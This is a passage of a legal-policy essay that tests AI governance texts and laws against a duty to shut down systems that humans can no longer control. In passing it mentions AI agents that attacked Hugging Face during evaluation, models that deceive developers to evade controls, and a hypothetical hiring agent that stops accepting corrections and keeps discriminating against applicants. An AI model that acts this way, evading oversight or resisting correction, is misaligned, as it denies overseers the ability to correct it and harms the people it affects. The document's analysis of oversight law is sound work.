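No other text discussed here gives such a broad power to stop a system, since the power depends on neither harm nor misbehaviour. But the committee did not say when anyone must use it. An operator who must keep AI under human control at all times arguably has to suspend a system that escapes it, though the operator could reply that restoring control would do just as well. The norms also don't specify who holds the right, which matters because letting passengers suspend a driverless train whenever they liked might be more dangerous than the fault they were worried about.

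The second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, treats loss of control as a distinct risk and recommends emergency means of halting systems. It links loss of control to halting more closely than the American texts do, but it still recommends a capability to stop systems rather than a duty to terminate them. Neither Chinese text credits the Universal Guidelines.

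### The General Assembly's request

On 21 March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted, without a vote, a resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. It called on states and, where applicable, other parties to "refrain from or cease the use" of AI systems that are impossible to operate in compliance with international human rights law or that pose undue risks to human rights.

Of all these texts, the resolution comes closest to the termination duty, differing only in its trigger. It identifies who should act and "calls upon" them to stop, without offering repair as an alternative. The resolution is not legally binding, but it plainly requests a specific act.

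The two triggers overlap more than they seem to. For example, a welfare office's software might cut off payments and no longer accept corrections. A man who loses his income by mistake then can't get it back, because nobody can change the result. If the fault is permanent, the office can't respect his rights while it uses the software, so it should stop using it under both rules.

The termination duty and the resolution don't always apply to the same cases. If an online shop loses control of the software that orders its cardboard boxes, only the termination duty applies, because probably nobody's human rights are at risk. Police who use facial recognition on peaceful protesters, and have full control of it, fall under the resolution alone. Cases like the second are far more common and usually more serious, which may explain why governments could agree on the resolution.

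The resolution more likely drew on a 2021 privacy report by the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights than on the guidelines. That report recommended a ban on AI applications that can't operate in compliance with international human rights law, in almost the same words as the resolution. The General Assembly credits neither the coalition nor CAIDP. If anything, the resolution may have influenced CAIDP, which asked the Assembly in September 2025 to have systems that undermine human rights terminated. The Assembly had requested something close to that 18 months before.

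### The Seoul commitments

Governments have also persuaded companies to make promises. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen companies signed them, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. Each agreed to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable. "In the extreme", they committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

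The clause names the responsible party, is worded as an obligation and can require a company to give up a product. It most closely resembles the coalition's duty not to start. The clause is less clear about a model that is already on sale when the company discovers the danger. "Not to deploy" could mean withdrawing the model or only refraining from new releases.

Each company also chooses its own thresholds. A commitment to stop if the company could no longer reliably correct a model would come very close to the termination duty, while one that covered only help with biological weapons would not address control at all. The companies do not credit the Universal Guidelines in their commitments, which leave the decision with the companies, as the guidelines do by default.

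### The results of the test

The table applies the four-part test to the closest provision in each text.

| Text | Responsible party | What it should do | Trigger | Ending the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioners' declaration, 2018 | Those who create or use AI | Help people to maintain control | None | Not mentioned |
| EU expert group's checklist, 2020 | Organisations that use the list | Say whether they can stop an operation | "When needed" | Only made possible |
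| Pentagon principles, 2020 | Defense Department | Build in a way to deactivate | Unintended behaviour | Only made possible |
| Executive Order 13960, 2020 | Civilian agencies | Correct or retire an application | Breach of the order | One option of two |
| UNESCO recommendation, 2021 | States and those who use AI | Keep people responsible | None | Not required |
| China's ethical norms, 2021 | Those who work with AI | Preserve a right to suspend | None | Only made possible |
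| NIST framework, 2023 | Organisations that use it | Cease development and deployment | Unacceptable risk | Required until the risk is manageable |
| Military declaration, 2023 | Endorsing states | Have a way to respond | Unintended behaviour | Given as an example |
| General Assembly resolution, 2024 | States and others | Cease using the system | Conflict with human rights | Required |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 16 companies | Not develop or deploy | Risk above a company's threshold | Required, but unclear for models on sale |
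| China's safety framework, 2025 | Developers and operators | Provide emergency means to halt | Emergencies | Only made possible |

None of the texts calls for shutting down a system solely because humans have lost control of it. The drafters were willing to call for off-switches, and several also supported shutdown on other grounds, such as a breach of human rights law or a risk above a set level. These grounds can be hard to prove, but courts and engineers have long experience with both. They have much less experience of deciding when a person has lost control of software.

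## Does any binding law require an operator to shut a system down?

Several binding laws can force an operator to stop using an AI system if the system breaks a rule or creates a risk, or if an official orders it. But no EU or US federal law is known to require a shutdown solely because people have lost control of a system. The EU's AI Act comes closest. It requires that people be able to oversee certain systems, and that companies correct, disable or remove systems that don't comply. Those duties begin in December 2027 at the earliest.

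### A kill function for traders

EU law has had a precise shutdown rule for algorithmic trading software since January 2018. The regulation, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 12 Kill functionality*, requires an investment firm that trades by algorithm to be able to cancel some or all of its unfilled orders immediately in an emergency, on every trading venue it uses. The UK kept the same wording after leaving the EU, in its own *Article 12 Kill functionality*.

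A firm can cancel an order to buy or sell shares until another trader accepts it. If a faulty program has sent 1,000 orders to three exchanges and other traders have accepted 400 of them, the kill function has to cancel the other 600 at once. It can't undo the 400 completed trades. The firm must also be able to identify which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order, so it can cancel only the faulty program's orders.

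ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, considers the function essential to risk management, particularly when an algorithm behaves unexpectedly. An inspector can easily check compliance because the rule specifies what the firm must cancel, where and how fast.

Exchanges have to provide a second layer. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), a copy of which is kept by the FCA, the British financial regulator, includes a kill function for trading venues. A venue can use it when a firm asks for help because it is technically unable to delete its own orders, when the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or after the market operator or a regulator has suspended the firm's trading. The first case matters most for the impossibility objection because it covers a firm that has lost its own means of stopping, and gives the venue a switch that the firm's software can't affect.

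The firm, though, still only needs a stop capability. Article 12 doesn't specify when the firm must cancel its orders or require it to switch off the program, which could send new orders a second later.

### The stop button in the AI Act

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the EU's general law on AI. Its main rules on stopping a system cover "high-risk" AI, which includes software that screens job applicants or scores borrowers, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it in its work. These terms are much clearer than the Public Voice coalition's "institution that has established an AI system".

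Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, as amended in July 2026, a provider must supply a high-risk system that its overseers can interrupt with a "stop" button or similar procedure. The system must then stop "in a safe state". If stopping a hospital's dosing software left patients without their drugs, it would not meet this requirement.

The staff must also be able to disregard or reverse the system's output, and to remain aware that people tend to rely too heavily on software. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", and the provider has to build safeguards into the system only when technically feasible. Article 14 gives staff the means to stop a system but leaves the decision to them.

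### Correct it, disable it or recall it

According to the European Commission's *Article 20*, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act must "immediately" make it comply, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, as appropriate.

Articles 14 and 20 together come close to the termination duty. If nobody can effectively oversee a recruitment system while it is in use, the system doesn't meet Article 14, and the provider must act at once. The provider may repair the system, but if human control is "no longer possible", as the coalition put it, repair isn't an option and the provider has to withdraw, disable or recall the system. Withdrawal, as the Act uses the word, only keeps further copies off the market. To stop the copies that employers already have, the provider would have to disable or recall them.

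A provider could reply that Article 14 requires only that staff be able to intervene in a system's operation "or" interrupt it, so software that doesn't respond to any correction might still comply if its stop button works. I think a regulator would have the stronger argument, because staff must also be able to detect and address anomalies, and their oversight must aim to minimise risks to people. But no court has decided the point, and the termination duty is most useful when a system can be stopped but not corrected.

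The two articles also fail the four-part test, since no single rule makes loss of control the trigger.

Deployers have less choice, because they cannot repair a system instead of suspending it. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires an employer or other deployer to monitor the system and to suspend its use if there is reason to consider that it may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must also tell the provider and the authorities without undue delay. The duty to suspend depends on risk, so a deployer that loses control of a system without endangering anyone may keep using it. Read literally, the duty also excludes risks that arise when the deployer ignores the instructions, although ignoring them breaks a separate rule.

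The most exact stopping rule in the same article applies to police who use AI to identify a suspect from recorded images. They generally need authorisation from a judge or an administrative authority, at the latest within 48 hours. If it is refused, they must stop that use "with immediate effect" and delete the personal data linked to it. The duty depends on a dated decision, so everyone involved can tell whether it has begun, but loss of control has no such date.

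### Duties that have not begun

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. Under the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they take effect on 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as recruitment and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament and Council delayed the duties in their *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act. The legislators said technical standards and national authorities were behind schedule, making compliance more burdensome than expected.

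Even after those dates, many systems will be exempt, because the duties cover a high-risk system already on the market only if its design later changes significantly. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030. A private employer could therefore use recruitment software from 2026 for years without ever having a duty under the Act to suspend it.

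The Act also excludes most research and testing before a system reaches the market. The high-risk duties would probably not have covered the agents that attacked Hugging Face, since OpenAI was still evaluating them.

### American agencies

In the United States, the closest federal rule binds only the government. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which directs how federal agencies carry out the president's policies, issued memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). One paragraph has the heading "Termination of Non-Compliant AI", which sounds much like the twelfth principle.

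Under the rule, an agency first decides whether a use of AI is "high-impact", meaning that its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Software for traffic control, benefits and federal hiring is presumed to qualify. If the use is high-impact, the agency must follow minimum practices, including testing before deployment, an impact assessment, monitoring and human oversight. Agencies had 365 days, until April 2026, to document compliance. If a use doesn't comply, the agency "must safely discontinue" it.

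A benefits office that can no longer correct its software would struggle to show that it has suitable human oversight, so it would have to stop using the software. This requirement is stricter than the 2020 executive order, which let agencies plan a repair over several months. However, the duty to stop still depends on non-compliance, and the office may use the software again once it complies.

The exceptions are considerable. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement after finding in writing that meeting it would increase risks overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year, and the agency must publish a summary. Despite these checks, the systems an agency would find hardest to switch off are also the most likely to qualify for a waiver. Small pilot programmes are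 exempt if the officer approves them, the memorandum doesn't cover national security systems, and it calls for a fail-safe only "when practicable".

A member of the public can't enforce any of this, because the memorandum creates no rights outside the government. A commenter on its 2024 predecessor doubted that OMB could order agencies to stop using AI at all. OMB (2024) replied that its authority came partly from the AI in Government Act of 2020.

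### Officials who can order a withdrawal

The EU's powers over the largest models are already in force. *Article 93* lets the European Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model, which can perform many different tasks and which other companies use to build products. Under *Article 101*, a provider that intentionally or negligently ignores such a request faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher.

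The Commission may act "where necessary and appropriate", which neither requires it to prove a loss of control nor obliges it to act when one occurs. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) describes withdrawal as a measure for serious cases, which is narrower than the article's wording but probably a fair prediction of how the power will be used. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says officials prefer to try "technical compliance dialogues" first and keep the formal powers, available since 2 August 2026, for cases where dialogue isn't enough. The Commission is not known to have requested a withdrawal.

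National authorities have a similar power over AI systems, rather than the models underneath them. Under the European Commission's *Article 79*, an authority that suspects a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights evaluates the system. If it finds a breach of the Act, it orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system within 15 working days at most. If the company does too little, the authority can itself take the system off the national market. This power takes effect on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79*. But a company can't breach the high-risk rules before they apply, so for now authorities have few grounds for using this power against a system that nobody can correct.

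Fifteen working days is three weeks, and that period starts only after the evaluation. The attack on Hugging Face lasted three days. A procedure like this can keep a dangerous product off the market, but once a system is already doing damage, only the company can stop it in time.

According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*, the Commission's AI Office has also been the sole supervisor of most systems built on their provider's own model since August 2026. It can inspect premises, order corrective action and impose daily penalties on a company that refuses. This puts the decision with officials who see both the model and the product. However, the office must share its preliminary findings with the company before it formally finds a breach, and it may hold a dialogue before requesting any measure.

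### Loss of control as a legal term

Two recent texts use loss of control as a category with legal consequences. The first is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but the code gives providers of the most advanced models a way to show that they meet the AI Act's binding duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks. According to the Commission, most of the relevant providers have signed.

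The code lists loss of control among four risks that signatories must always assess, along with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A signatory may proceed with a model only if it judges these risks acceptable. Otherwise it must reduce them and, "as necessary", restrict, withdraw or recall the model. This links loss of control to withdrawal more directly than any other text with legal weight. The requirement also applies when a signatory can foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable, much as the coalition's draft of 9 October 2018 required action in advance.

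The company defines in advance how much risk it will accept, though, and withdrawing the model is only one of its options. A model could resist correction in minor ways without exceeding that level. The code's duty to discontinue is therefore conditional and based on the risk of losing control.

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, is mainly about disclosure. It requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. These incidents include a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. An attack on a company's computers that injures nobody would not fit that category, but it might fit another, which covers models that deceive their developers to get around controls.

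Larger developers must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades control. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If a developer promises in its plan to shut down a model it can't control, the state can enforce that promise. But the statute doesn't require the promise, and a developer can change its plan as long as it publishes the new version with its reasons. A $1 million penalty is also small for a company with billions in revenue that wants to keep a profitable model running.

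### The shutdown clause that Newsom vetoed

A year earlier, California nearly adopted a stronger rule. State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have required developers to build in the ability to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before training a very large model. It would have applied mainly to models that took more than 10^26 calculations and $100 million to train. A full shutdown meant stopping the training and the operation of the model and all versions of it under the developer's control.

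The bill also required a written safety protocol stating when the developer would use this ability. It called for the developer to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. Data-centre operators whose customers bought enough computing power to train such a model would have needed their own means of shutting it off, as exchanges do under the trading rule. SB 1047 would therefore have required two separate means of shutdown, but it would have left each developer to set the conditions for using its own.

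Supporters, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, considered the bill a bare minimum. A shutdown mechanism is of little use unless it is built before an emergency, and several companies had already promised to voluntarily manage the dangers the bill addressed.

The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li objected to the shutdown requirement in particular. She argued that programmers would hesitate to build on openly released models if the original developer might have them deleted. By the time the bill passed, the requirement covered only copies that the developer controlled, which largely addressed her concern. But this also meant that nobody would have been required to be able to stop copies that other people had downloaded. Opponents could still argue that the bill's other duties would discourage developers from releasing their models openly.

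Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024 for a different reason. He thought it singled out large and expensive models, even though smaller, specialised ones might be as dangerous, and took no account of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. This is a good argument against using size as the only test, but a weaker one against shutdown mechanisms, since the bill could have required them for dangerous small systems too. SB 53 kept the focus on large models and dropped the shutdown requirement.

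### The treaty, and the laws of 2026

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, opened for signature in September 2024, is the first treaty on AI intended to be legally binding. It requires each party to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government could therefore consider banning facial recognition at protests, decide against it and still comply. The clause also applies to kinds of use, so it is of little help when a single system stops accepting instructions. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and is not known to have entered into force.

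No law passed in 2026 is known to have responded to that summer's incidents by creating a duty to shut systems down or a new state power to do so. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline* (2026) dates the Digital Omnibus, the EU's main AI legislation of the year, to 8 July, three days before the attack on Hugging Face began. The Omnibus gave the AI Office more power and postponed the duties that companies would have had to carry out on their own.

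### A hiring agent that nobody can steer

Suppose a developer sells an AI agent that screens job applications, built on its own general-purpose model. A French retailer, a Texan retailer and a US federal agency all use it. The agent then stops responding to corrections. The developer tells it to stop marking down people who have taken career breaks, many of them mothers, but it continues even after updates. The developer can still turn off the servers, and the termination duty would require it to do so.

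In late 2026, the AI Act would not automatically require anyone to stop the agent. If the model is among the most advanced, its developer must assess and mitigate systemic risks, but a biased hiring tool may not be a risk on that scale. The Commission could request that the developer withdraw the model, though this would also affect every customer who uses it for something else. Data protection and equality law might give rejected applicants a claim against the French retailer, but only after they had been harmed.

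If the developer instead launches the agent in early 2028, it must correct, disable or recall the agent immediately, unless it can persuade the AI Office that a working off switch is enough oversight. The French retailer must suspend its use of the agent, because the agent threatens the applicants' right to equal treatment. If the developer has a turnover of EUR 10 billion, the maximum fine is EUR 300 million. If the developer defies an order, the AI Office could add daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover, or about EUR 1.4 million a day.

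Under American federal law, the agency must safely stop using the agent unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver, but the memorandum sets no fine. No general federal statute requires the Texan retailer or the developer to switch the agent off. The Federal Trade Commission could act if the developer's conduct was unfair or deceptive, and the retailer could be liable for discrimination. If the software drove cars instead, federal vehicle law would require the manufacturer to remedy a safety defect, so the answer depends heavily on the industry.

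| Who | Late 2026 | 2028, if the agent is launched that year | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, in the EU | Must withdraw the model if the Commission requests it | Must correct, disable or recall the agent immediately | 3 per cent of turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher, plus daily penalties in 2028 |
| French retailer | No duty to stop under the AI Act | Must suspend use | 3 per cent of turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher |
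| US federal agency | Must discontinue use unless it has a waiver | The same, if the memorandum still applies | None in the memorandum |
| Developer and Texan retailer, in the US | No general federal duty to stop | The same, under present law | Depends on other laws, such as those on discrimination |

Whether the high-risk duties apply depends too much on the launch date. If the developer had put the agent on the market in 2026, the duties would apply to it only after a significant change to its design. An agent that no longer accepts updates is unlikely to undergo such a change, so the loss of control could help keep it exempt from those duties.
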